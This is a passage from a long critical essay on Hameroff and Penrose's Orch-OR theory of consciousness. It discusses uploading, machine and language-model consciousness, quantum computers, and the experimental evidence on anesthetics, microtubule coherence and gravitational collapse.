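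Hameroff and Kurzweil disagree less about machine intelligence than this suggests. In reply to comments on his Lifeboat Foundation post, Hameroff wrote that consciousness depends on quantum effects that intelligence does not need, and that computers can be intelligent without being conscious. So he could accept Kurzweil's point about the Turing test and still deny that the machine was conscious.

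AI's performance in 2026 counts against the capacity claim, if that claim concerns what intelligence requires. No computer comes near 10²⁷ operations per second, yet AI systems prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Either microtubules do far less computing than Hameroff estimated, or such reasoning does not need most of the computing they do. He could accept the second option and say that the rest supports the life of the cell, or consciousness. But then AI researchers were right to leave it out when they estimated how much computing power thinking requires.

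### Moving a mind into microtubules

Hameroff's 1987 book, *Ultimate Computing*, ends with a plan for uploading. A surgeon or a swarm of tiny probes would read the patterns in a person's microtubules, perhaps through the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Engineers would use the person's genes to produce tubulin, which would assemble itself into an array of about 10¹⁵ units to receive the patterns. Large arrays would sag under their own weight, so Hameroff suggested keeping them in orbit, where the minds of dying people could live on indefinitely and even mingle to avoid loneliness. Anesthesiologists would manage the arrays' chemistry. He called the plan science fiction, but he reprinted the chapter in the Lifeboat Foundation post and still thought such arrays might preserve consciousness.

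In 1987 he also considered a different receiver, an array of artificial nanoscale automata, perhaps superconducting. He believed then that the pattern of information mattered, so the material could vary. Under Orch-OR, the material could no longer vary freely. In 2016 he argued at length with the neuroscientist Michael Cerullo in the comments on Cerullo's interview *Scott Aaronson On The Relevance Of Quantum Mechanics To Brain Preservation*. He wrote there that an array of microtubules without neurons would offer the best chance of downloading consciousness. So he has never given up on uploading as such, but he rejects whole brain emulation, in which a classical computer simulates the brain, because nothing in the simulation undergoes an organised collapse.

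His view would also make the scan much harder. He holds that microtubules store long-term memory, and he told Hunt that each tubulin can be in one of about 30 chemical forms. Recording a tubulin's form takes about five bits, so a neuron with a billion tubulins would need some 600 megabytes and a brain about 60 exabytes (60 billion gigabytes). This is again an obstacle of size, which better technology could overcome. Quantum physics allows stable chemical forms to be copied, though it forbids copying an unknown superposition. Under Orch-OR, writing the same memories into two arrays of microtubules could apparently produce two conscious people who remember the same childhood.

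Gradual replacement is a harder case for Hameroff. At the 2009 Summit, Chalmers recommended replacing neurons with digital equivalents one at a time while the patient stays awake, to preserve the person's identity. Kurzweil saw no problem with mechanical parts, because the brain constantly replaces its own material. Hameroff can easily answer Kurzweil, since the brain replaces tubulin with more tubulin and a digital device contains none.

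The effect on the patient is less clear. Every replacement removes tubulins that could join the superposition. By Penrose's formula, halving the number of tubulins doubles the time to collapse, so moments of experience that came every 25 milliseconds would come every 50, then every 100. The brain might delay this by recruiting neurons elsewhere, since by the 2014 estimate 20,000 are enough. Eventually the superposition would take longer to collapse than it could stay isolated, and consciousness would stop.

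If the devices work as intended, the patient behaves normally and keeps insisting that colours look as bright as ever. Chalmers has long argued that such a patient would be absurdly wrong about her own experience, and that it is more reasonable to think her consciousness survives. Hameroff could reply that she gradually becomes a zombie, which fits what he told Cerullo in 2016, that a brain computing without Orch-OR would behave as if conscious. Or he could deny that digital devices can reproduce what neurons do, on the grounds that collapses in the microtubules affect when a real neuron fires in a way that no program can reproduce. The second reply fits his present doubts about zombies. If it is correct, patients should start to behave differently as more neurons are replaced, however accurately engineers copy the electrical behaviour of each neuron's membrane.

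In 2015 Hameroff thought he already had evidence of this kind. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped their connections. The real worm swims, feeds and mates, but Hameroff wrote that the simulated worm "just lies there". He taunted Cerullo with this, and Cerullo replied that the simulation project was doing fine and that maps and emulations of larger brains would follow.

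Later work supports Cerullo. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a simulated *C. elegans* that wriggles towards food in a virtual environment. In the same year Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 100,000 neurons of the fruit fly's brain as simple firing units, and correctly predicted which cells trigger feeding movements. Neither model includes any computing in microtubules. The early simulations failed because a wiring diagram does not give the strength of each connection, and the worm's modellers had to fit those strengths to recordings. Neither model reproduces everything the animal does, so something inside the neurons may still matter, but Hameroff can no longer cite a simulated worm's failure to move as evidence.

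### Consciousness after death

Hameroff denies that a person could survive as a program, but he allows that a person might survive without a body. In the 2015 essay he wrote that consciousness could conceivably exist without biology, at deep levels of space-time geometry, held together by entanglement. He mentioned out-of-body experiences, an afterlife and reincarnation as possibilities. In 2025 he told Hunt that a burst of brain activity seen in some dying patients might be a near-death experience if doctors revive them and "maybe the soul leaving the body" if they do not.

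Orch-OR treats a conscious moment as an event in the structure of space-time. If that is right, neurons are one way to organise such events, and perhaps not the only way. Hameroff imagines that a soul leaving the brain would keep its entanglement, but a digital copy preserves only the brain's information.

The theory allows consciousness to survive death only in a very weak sense. In the theory, consciousness depends on microtubules to isolate the superposition, feed in information and store memories, and microtubules fall apart after death. According to Hameroff and Penrose, collapses without this organisation have no memory or meaning, so a surviving consciousness would need some other structure to perform these functions, and Hameroff has not described one. He holds computers to a much stricter standard. Danaylov quotes him as saying that scientists who cannot explain consciousness inside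 the brain cannot call it impossible outside it, but someone who thinks computers might be conscious could make the same argument.

### Language models and the chemistry of carbon

In the 2025 interview, Hameroff said he expected language models to pass various Turing tests but did not think this would make them conscious. He denied that he was changing the rules after the fact, saying he had never thought the test would be much use once AI became sophisticated. When Hunt described chatbots that urged users to contact a philosopher and argue that the chatbots were conscious, Hameroff suspected a hoax, then said several times that he did not know.

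He was harsher about Chalmers, who he thought had switched sides, called conscious AI inevitable and forgotten the hard problem. He suspected that AI money was the reason, but gave no evidence. The charge of switching sides is unfair, because Chalmers was already arguing at the 2009 Summit that an upload with the same functional organisation would be the same person. His published estimates also fall well short of inevitability. In 2023 he put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under ten percent. The hard problem is also no easier to solve for brains than for computers.

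Chalmers had asked what the fundamental difference between carbon and silicon could be, since both are just elements. Hameroff called this "incredibly stupid". He said that what matters is organic carbon, which forms aromatic rings, rather than carbon as such. In benzene, the simplest example, six carbon atoms form a flat ring and share some of their electrons around the whole ring. These mobile electrons respond easily to those of neighbouring rings. Hameroff says in *Orch OR* that each tubulin contains 86 amino acids with such rings. They cluster in oily regions that keep water out, where he thinks quantum states can survive and anesthetics act.

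This reply is fair as chemistry, because silicon chips do not compute with anything like these rings. But aromatic rings also occur in petrol and polystyrene, so they cannot be enough for consciousness. Silicon also has quantum effects, although Hameroff sometimes suggests otherwise. Transistors depend on them, and physicists have built quantum bits in silicon.

Penrose's threshold does not favour carbon either. It depends on mass and displacement, and a silicon nucleus is 2.3 times as heavy as a carbon nucleus. Under the formula Gm²/a, where the radius a grows as the cube root of the mass, a silicon nucleus shifted by its own radius contributes about four times as much gravitational energy. So Hameroff would have to argue that organic molecules are better at keeping a large superposition isolated in warm conditions. That is a claim about engineering, and it does not support his statement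 that silicon can never be conscious.

Hameroff told Hunt that AI can do a lot of damage whether or not it is conscious, especially in the wrong hands, and that a conscious AI might at least have some empathy. He worries less that machines will rebel than that the people behind them will persuade the public that AI is conscious and should run the banks and the government.

### Whether behaviour needs feelings

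Hameroff expects unconscious models to pass Turing tests. This is hard to reconcile with his new view of zombies, which comes from his work on the origin of life. In a chapter he wrote in 2017, he imagined molecules with aromatic rings clumping together in the primordial soup until they reached Penrose's threshold and had flashes of experience. In his account, some of these flashes were pleasant, the molecules rearranged themselves to have more of them, and life grew out of this search for pleasure long before there were genes or brains. He argues that without pleasant feelings, early creatures would have had no reason to look for food or avoid being eaten.

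The standard account of evolution needs no such reason. Creatures that happened to move towards food left more descendants, whether or not they felt anything. The first step of Hameroff's story also conflicts with his own theory, which holds that unorganised collapses leave no memory. A molecule could not seek to repeat a pleasure if it kept no trace of it. Hameroff plans to work with Dante Lauretta, who led the NASA mission that brought back material from the asteroid Bennu, to look for quantum oscillations in the samples and see whether anesthetics suppress them in proportion to the drugs' strength in animals. A match would be remarkable, but it would show that anesthetics act on very old kinds of molecule, not that the molecules had felt anything.

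If Hameroff is right about evolution, though, he could say that feelings were needed to produce behaviour like ours in the first place but not to imitate it, since language models learn from text written by people who have feelings. Similarly, a loudspeaker can play a recording of a cry of pain without feeling anything, although someone had to be in pain for the recording to be made. This is probably his best way to reconcile the two views, but it implies that zombies are possible after all, because a machine could inherit our behaviour without the feelings behind it.

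Training by reward makes the difficulty worse. Developers also score what their models do and adjust them towards higher scores, which produces systems that pursue goals through many steps. If Hameroff replies that a numerical score is not a feeling, then goal-seeking does not require feelings and his argument about early life fails. If he maintains that it does require them, he has to count these systems as conscious. In 2009 he held the more consistent position that intelligence and consciousness can each occur without the other, as the daydreaming driver and the meditator show.

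### Quantum computers

Unlike a classical computer, a quantum computer holds its bits in superposition. In 2016 Hameroff told Cerullo that if such a computer ended its calculation by objective reduction, consciousness would occur. He had asked Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's work on quantum computing, about this possibility in a machine made by D-Wave. Neven answered that premature collapse would be a "problem".

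Hameroff does not think that present quantum computers reach the threshold for collapsing by themselves. The D-Wave computer uses electrons, he pointed out, which have too little mass to reach it in any reasonable time. Engineers also end a calculation by measuring the quantum bits, long before the bits could collapse by themselves. In Orch-OR, the measuring device and its surroundings then supply the mass needed for collapse, and the outcome is random.

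The figures for the brain suggest what a conscious machine would need. If 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins collapse after 25 milliseconds, the material in superposition weighs about four nanograms, roughly as much as a few human cells. Every atomic nucleus in it would have to be in two places at once, in one shared state that carries information and stays isolated until the collapse. A collapse after 10⁻⁷ seconds would need 10¹⁵ tubulins, which weigh about a fifth of a milligram.

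Cerullo argued that working quantum computers will refute Orch-OR, because the theory implies that their qubits should collapse too early. Hameroff's point about mass is a good answer. A machine that keeps its superpositions far below the threshold for collapse does not test the theory, so its success is not evidence against it.

Hameroff puts his hopes in computers made of organic molecules, which Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has begun to work on. Aromatic rings in a helical arrangement, like a microtubule's, would organise themselves, oscillate and compute without the extreme cold that superconducting machines need, and engineers would communicate with them by light. Hameroff regards neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of neurons in ordinary electronics, as progress but still far from the quantum properties of microtubules. He is also interested in the work of the roboticist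 Suzanne Gildert, who connects robots to D-Wave computers over the internet. He says the result for now is a robot run by a quantum computer, not a quantum robot.

If someone built the organic machine, Hameroff could not use its conversation to show that it was conscious, because he has rejected that test for language models. Physicists could check whether its superpositions collapsed by themselves after the time given by Penrose's formula, and whether anesthetic gases stopped the process. Even if both results were as Hameroff hopes, the machine might feel nothing, unless Penrose is also right that a collapse is an experience.

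## Whether microtubules can do what the theory requires

For Orch-OR to be right about brains, anesthetics must remove consciousness by acting on microtubules, microtubules must hold a large superposition until it collapses, and gravity must cause the collapse. Hameroff's evidence is strongest on anesthetics, his own field, but a role for microtubules in anesthesia would also be consistent with ordinary biology.

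### Anesthetics and olive oil

Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more readily an anesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the stronger it is. The Meyer–Overton correlation holds over several orders of magnitude, and for substances as different as ether and xenon, a gas of single atoms. Such different substances can hardly all fit one site on a protein the way a key fits a lock. Hameroff infers that they settle in oily pockets inside proteins and act through van der Waals forces, weak attractions of quantum origin that arise when the electron clouds of neighbouring molecules shift in step. He thinks anesthetics use these forces to disturb the superpositions in tubulin without forming or breaking a chemical bond.

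The neuroscientist Michael Wiest of Wellesley College also defends Orch-OR, in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025). He points out that half a dose of isoflurane plus half a dose of cyclopropane works as one full dose, although isoflurane acts strongly on GABA receptors (membrane proteins that quiet neurons) and cyclopropane hardly affects them. In 2008 Edmond Eger and colleagues could find no combination of membrane channels that explained the whole pattern. Wiest thinks a single target would explain it better. He cites computer models of eight anesthetics in which more potent drugs disrupt vibrations inside tubulin more. But Ma and Wang, philosophers at Xiamen University, note that this match exists only in computer models.

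Most anesthesiologists think anesthetics act at the cell membrane. According to *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals*, a 2026 review, isoflurane works mainly by strengthening the currents through GABA-A receptors, and certain mutations in these receptors weaken its effect. The receptors are probably not the only targets of anesthetics. In *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4*, Quintana, Morgan and colleagues (2012) observe that studies of whole animals have not supported the idea that they are, and that defects in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, can make animals and children hypersensitive to anesthetic gases.

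Several targets could produce the Meyer–Overton correlation if they all have similar oily pockets. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anesthetics inhibit luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, at concentrations close to those that anesthetize animals. The correlation is therefore evidence about the kind of pocket anesthetics act on, but not much about which protein the pocket is in. Van der Waals forces act in every protein, so their quantum origin is not evidence of a lasting superposition.

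Wiest also cites a 2018 experiment in which xenon isotopes with nuclear spin, a magnetic property of the nucleus, were weaker anesthetics in mice than isotopes without it. This is harder to explain by ordinary binding, because isotopes of an element have nearly the same chemistry. Ma and Wang reply that spin can change the yield of some chemical reactions, an effect that would need neither microtubules nor entanglement between neurons.

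### Drugs that stabilise microtubules

If anesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay anesthesia. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight male rats in Wiest's laboratory, in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They put each rat in a chamber with 4 percent isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex, meaning that it stayed on its back for 30 seconds after someone turned it over. After three to six sessions, they injected the rat with epothilone B, a cancer drug that enters the brain, and then tested it in eight to eleven more. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex after the drug (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight took longer than before. The people timing the rats did not know which injections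 contained the drug.

The drug sessions always came last, so the rats may have slowed because they had become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues put this effect at 40 seconds at most. But they also tested four rats that never had the drug, and these slowed by 69 seconds as well, over about 70 days. When the same four rats resumed after a break, with sessions every two or three days, they slowed by 4.5 seconds a day, exactly the rate of the drugged rats. That rate alone would add some 40 to 50 seconds to the average over the period after the injection. When Khan and colleagues left out eight outlying results, the confidence interval for the delay fell to between 13 and 43 seconds. The drug may well have had an effect, but without a parallel control group we cannot tell how large it was.

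Later work in mice did have control groups. Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, measured the concentration of isoflurane at which half the animals lost the reflex. With epothilone D, a close relative of the rats' drug, the concentration fell from 0.97 to 0.75 percent, so the mice became easier to anesthetize. With paclitaxel, another stabiliser, it rose slightly, from 0.98 to 1.05. The study confirms that such drugs affect anesthesia, but the larger effect was the opposite of the one predicted. The mice had daily injections for two weeks and most of the rats had only one, which may account for the difference from the rat result. Ma and Wang nevertheless say that the study broadly replicated that result, and Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, call it a dramatic confirmation.

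Evidence from patients is also mixed. Women who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy before breast cancer surgery had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first incision and needed more opioids, but they did not need significantly more anesthetic.

Even if better experiments show that isoflurane works partly through microtubules, the cause could be a failure of ordinary transport inside neurons, as with colchicine. That would weaken signalling at the synapses without any quantum state. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may fit this account, but they answer that isoflurane seems to weaken synapses through other proteins and through mitochondria, so microtubules could have another role. That is a reason to look for a quantum effect, but their experiment measured only how long rats took to stop righting themselves.

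### How long a superposition could last

The physicist Max Tegmark put numbers on the objection that superpositions cannot last in warm, wet tissue. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, which appeared in a journal in 2000, calculated how quickly a single nearby ion would reveal where a superposed charge is. For microtubules his formula is

τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

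Here a is the distance to the ion, m its mass, T the temperature, N the number of electron charges in superposition and s the distance between their two positions. The other symbols are constants of nature. A larger charge or a wider separation has a more detectable effect on the surroundings, so the superposition ends sooner. Tegmark calculated that it would last 10⁻¹³ seconds.

In 2002, Hameroff and the physicists Hagan and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, objecting that Tegmark had analysed a model nobody held. He had imagined a kink, a travelling boundary where the electrical polarity of the tubulins flips, in two places at once along the tube. In Orch-OR, each tubulin is in a superposition of its own two states, so Hameroff and his colleagues changed Tegmark's inputs to match.

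| | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the electrical disturbance | a net charge of about 940 electrons | electric dipoles, with no net charge |
| Distance between the two positions | at least 24 nanometres | about a femtometre |
| Weakening of electric forces by the surroundings | none | tenfold |
| Time before decoherence | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

They added that a gel of the protein actin might surround bundles of microtubules and keep ions ten times further away. This would extend the time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds, long enough even for the 25-millisecond version of the theory.

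Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark had the wrong model. Their own estimate of how long the superposition lasts depends mostly on the distance they assumed between the two superposed positions, which accounts for about seven of the eight or nine powers of ten between their result and his. They used a femtometre, which is the right scale for Penrose's gravitational energy, because that energy hardly grows once a nucleus is clear of its first position. But ions respond to the full distance that charge moves. In the original theory tubulin changed shape, and Wiest and Puniani give the movement as 0.2 nanometres, which is 200,000 times as far. If we put that distance into the formula of Hagan and colleagues and leave the rest unchanged, the superposition lasts less than 10⁻⁹ seconds.

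They also noticed that superpositions get shorter-lived as the temperature falls in Tegmark's formula, but longer-lived in actual quantum devices. This is a fair criticism, but they acknowledge that their corrected formula has the same fault. They have shown that 10⁻¹³ seconds is unreliable but have not found a reliable number to replace it. In 2004 Luiz Pinguelli Rosa and Jean Faber recalculated the time in *Quantum Models of Mind* and got about 10⁻⁹ seconds for one kind of interaction and 10⁻¹⁶ for another.

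Supporters of Orch-OR answer that living cells are not in thermal equilibrium. A laser keeps its light coherent at room temperature because it constantly takes in energy, and Herbert Fröhlich had suggested that proteins might do something similar. Jeffrey Reimers, Laura McKemmish and colleagues examined this idea in 2009 and concluded that a coherent state of the required kind would need far more energy than a cell could provide. Wiest objects that they modelled straight chains of molecules instead of tubes. A tube might behave differently, but someone would have to show that it does.

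Other critics doubted that the brain has any use for such a state. Christof Koch and Klaus Hepp argued in 2006 that brain tissue interacts too strongly with its surroundings to be a promising quantum computer, and that neurobiologists have found no task that requires one. Abninder Litt and colleagues argued the same year that ordinary neural computation explains mental abilities better than quantum computation does. Danko Georgiev, who is open to quantum theories of mind, objected that Orch-OR does not explain why a nerve ending releases its chemical signal at some times and not others.

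### From changing shape to dipoles

The 1996 theory used two shapes of tubulin as the two states of a quantum bit. In a second 2009 paper, McKemmish, Reimers and colleagues argued that tubulin cannot switch in this way. The known change between a straighter and a more curved form accompanies the breakdown of GTP, a molecule that supplies chemical energy. That reaction is irreversible, but a superposition needs a change that can go smoothly in both directions. Switching many times a second would also use a lot of GTP and release a lot of heat. They added that the shared electrons of an aromatic ring, which Hameroff expected to drive the change of shape, do not have two positions to switch between because they are spread evenly around the ring.

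In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose dropped the change of shape, which avoids the problems with GTP and heat. The two states became the two directions of charge or spin in the electron clouds, which form electric or magnetic dipoles. In the revised proposal, chains of these dipoles wind around the microtubule and act together as one quantum bit. In a commentary published with the review, Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues complained that the new quantum bit was too vague to assess. Hameroff and Penrose replied that the dipole pathways were specific enough.

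Basing the theory on spin instead of electric dipoles makes isolation easier but Penrose's threshold harder to reach. When an electric dipole flips, charge moves, which affects the surrounding ions. Spin is much easier to isolate because it hardly affects nearby charges. But for the same reason it hardly moves any nuclei, and Penrose's threshold depends on moving mass.

### What experiments have measured

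Since 2014, Hameroff and Penrose's theory has required a superposition to last only about 10⁻⁷ seconds, but the superposition has to include about 10¹⁵ tubulins. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group reports that microtubules resonate at frequencies from kilohertz to terahertz, and that in cultured neurons these oscillations are related to firing. If other laboratories confirm this, it will be important for neuroscience, because standard models of firing leave microtubules out. But resonance is not in itself a quantum effect. Bells resonate too, and microtubules could oscillate at 10 megahertz without any superposition.

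Even sympathetic authors disagree about whether anyone has measured how long quantum coherence lasts in microtubules. Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), who want to strengthen the theory, write in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* that experiments have found coherence lasting 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ seconds in microtubules, though they concede that entanglement across neurons "has yet to be proven". Justin Echternach, an independent researcher who finds quantum effects in microtubules plausible, still called for a direct measurement of decoherence times as a necessary first step in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (October 2026), which suggests he does not think the earlier results settled the matter.

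The most careful optical work concerns tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues, among them Hameroff and Penrose, measured how far the absorbed energy travels from one tryptophan to another. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that it travelled 6.6 nanometres, and that the anesthetics isoflurane and etomidate reduced this to 5.8 and 5.6. The 6.6 nanometres is further than the simplest classical account of energy hopping between molecules predicts, but still less than the length of one tubulin, about 8 nanometres. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the anesthetics change how strongly the material around the tryptophans screens electrical forces, which could happen in many proteins.

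This experiment measured how long tryptophan stays excited before emitting light. Ma and Wang take the result to show a quantum state that lasts 10⁻⁸ seconds, only a factor of ten short of the requirement, but a molecule can stay excited long after its superposition with its neighbours has gone. Echternach puts electronic coherence at 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² seconds, which is at least 100,000 times too short. Ma and Wang suggest that Orch-OR could work with times as short as 10⁻¹² seconds. By Penrose's formula, however, a collapse that fast would need about 10²⁰ tubulins, ten times as many as they say the brain contains, unless the energy grows faster than the number of tubulins.

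In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported signs of superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light together, faster than they would separately. They found that whole microtubules turned more of the absorbed ultraviolet light into fluorescence than separate tubulins did. Wiest and Puniani call this decisive evidence of collective quantum effects at room temperature, but Echternach says it remains open whether the fluorescence proves superradiance. Even if it does, one shared excitation moves almost no mass, while Orch-OR requires the nuclei in an enormous number of tubulins to be in two places at once. No optical experiment has come close to showing that.

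Wiest also relies on brain scans by Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez, who found a magnetic resonance signal that followed the heartbeat in awake people and interpreted it as a sign of entanglement. Critics suspect that blood flow and brain movement produced the signal, and Ma and Wang know of no independent replication. The scans also do not identify microtubules as the source. The neuroscientists Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and Manjarrez welcome quantum mathematics as a tool for modelling thought, but they conclude in *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026) that no study has shown entanglement, long-lived coherence or collapse in neural tissue by the standards that physicists apply to controlled quantum systems.

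### Testing gravity-driven collapse

Physicists can test objective reduction without any biology. In Lajos Diósi's version of gravitational collapse, the collapses give particles small random pushes, which make charged particles emit radiation. In 2021, Sandro Donadi and colleagues, including Diósi, reported a search for this radiation using a germanium detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where the rock blocks most cosmic rays.

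The predicted radiation depends on how concentrated the model takes mass to be. If it treats each nucleus as a very small ball, the pushes are stronger and produce more radiation. Penrose had suggested setting the ball's size to the spread of the nucleus's quantum state, which in the cold germanium crystal is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. The detector recorded so little radiation that the size must be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about ten times larger. Because the predicted radiation is proportional to the inverse cube of this size, the simplest version of the model predicted over a thousand times more than the data allow.

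This is a problem for Orch-OR's calculations, which treat a carbon nucleus as a ball less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres in radius. If the new limit applies, moving a nucleus by its own radius produces at least 10¹³ times less gravitational energy than Hameroff and Penrose assumed. A collapse in 25 milliseconds would then need more than 10²³ tubulins instead of 2 × 10¹⁰, and the whole brain has about 10¹⁹. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues examined several versions of Orch-OR and found all of them highly implausible if collapse follows the simplest gravitational model.

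Penrose can deny that collapse pushes particles about or makes them radiate, because he never adopted Diósi's equations. He specified how long a superposition lasts on average but not how it ends. The underground result does not refute this version of the theory. A direct test would put an object large enough to reach the threshold into superposition and see whether it collapsed in about the predicted time. In 2003 Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a tiny mirror that a single photon would push into two positions at once.

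### Whether Orch-OR can be falsified

In 2021 Hameroff called Orch-OR the most complete and "most easily falsifiable" theory of consciousness. He has some grounds for this. Penrose's formula contains definite quantities, and in 1998 Hameroff published twenty testable predictions, which is more than most theorists of consciousness have offered.

Several of Hameroff's predictions have found support. He predicted that gap junctions would link cortical neurons that fire in synchrony, and neuroscientists found such links the next year, mostly between inhibitory cells. He predicted high-frequency excitations in microtubules, which Bandyopadhyay's group has reported. He also expected drugs that stabilise microtubules to help in Alzheimer's disease, and some have improved memory in mice. But other theories lead to the same expectations. Electric current passes through gap junctions, and Alzheimer's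 disease affects tau, a protein that supports microtubules, so neither the gap junction finding nor the drug results are a reason to prefer quantum collapse.

Tubulins can line up in two patterns, the A-lattice and the B-lattice. Hameroff predicted that microtubules in cortical dendrites would have mainly the A-lattice, which suits the winding pathways of his quantum computation. But structural studies of microtubules have mostly found the B-lattice, with a single seam where the columns meet in the A pattern. Hameroff did not treat this as a refutation. The predictions that set Orch-OR apart, such as quantum correlations between microtubules in different neurons, remain unconfirmed.

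Khan and colleagues describe a more recent test, part of a research programme funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Supporters of Orch-OR predicted that microtubules would show quantum effects at ordinary temperatures and that anesthetics would reduce them. Khan and colleagues count Kalra's optical results as confirmation and say that no other theory in the programme did as well. But the predictions were easy to meet because supporters did not specify how long the effects should last or how many tubulins they should involve. A harder test would compare the effects of many anesthetics on real microtubules with those of similar molecules that do not anesthetize, to see whether more potent anesthetics cause more damping.

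Objections to the physics have changed the theory more than failed predictions have. Hameroff and Penrose replaced shapes with dipoles and shortened the required time. Scientists often improve a theory in this way, and the changes answered real objections, but they also mean that an experiment can refute one version without refuting the general idea. Wiest and Puniani add that if experiments rule out Penrose's form of collapse, other collapse theories could replace it. The theory would then still rely on microtubules, but it would lose the formula that Hameroff and Penrose present as its main advantage over other theories of consciousness.
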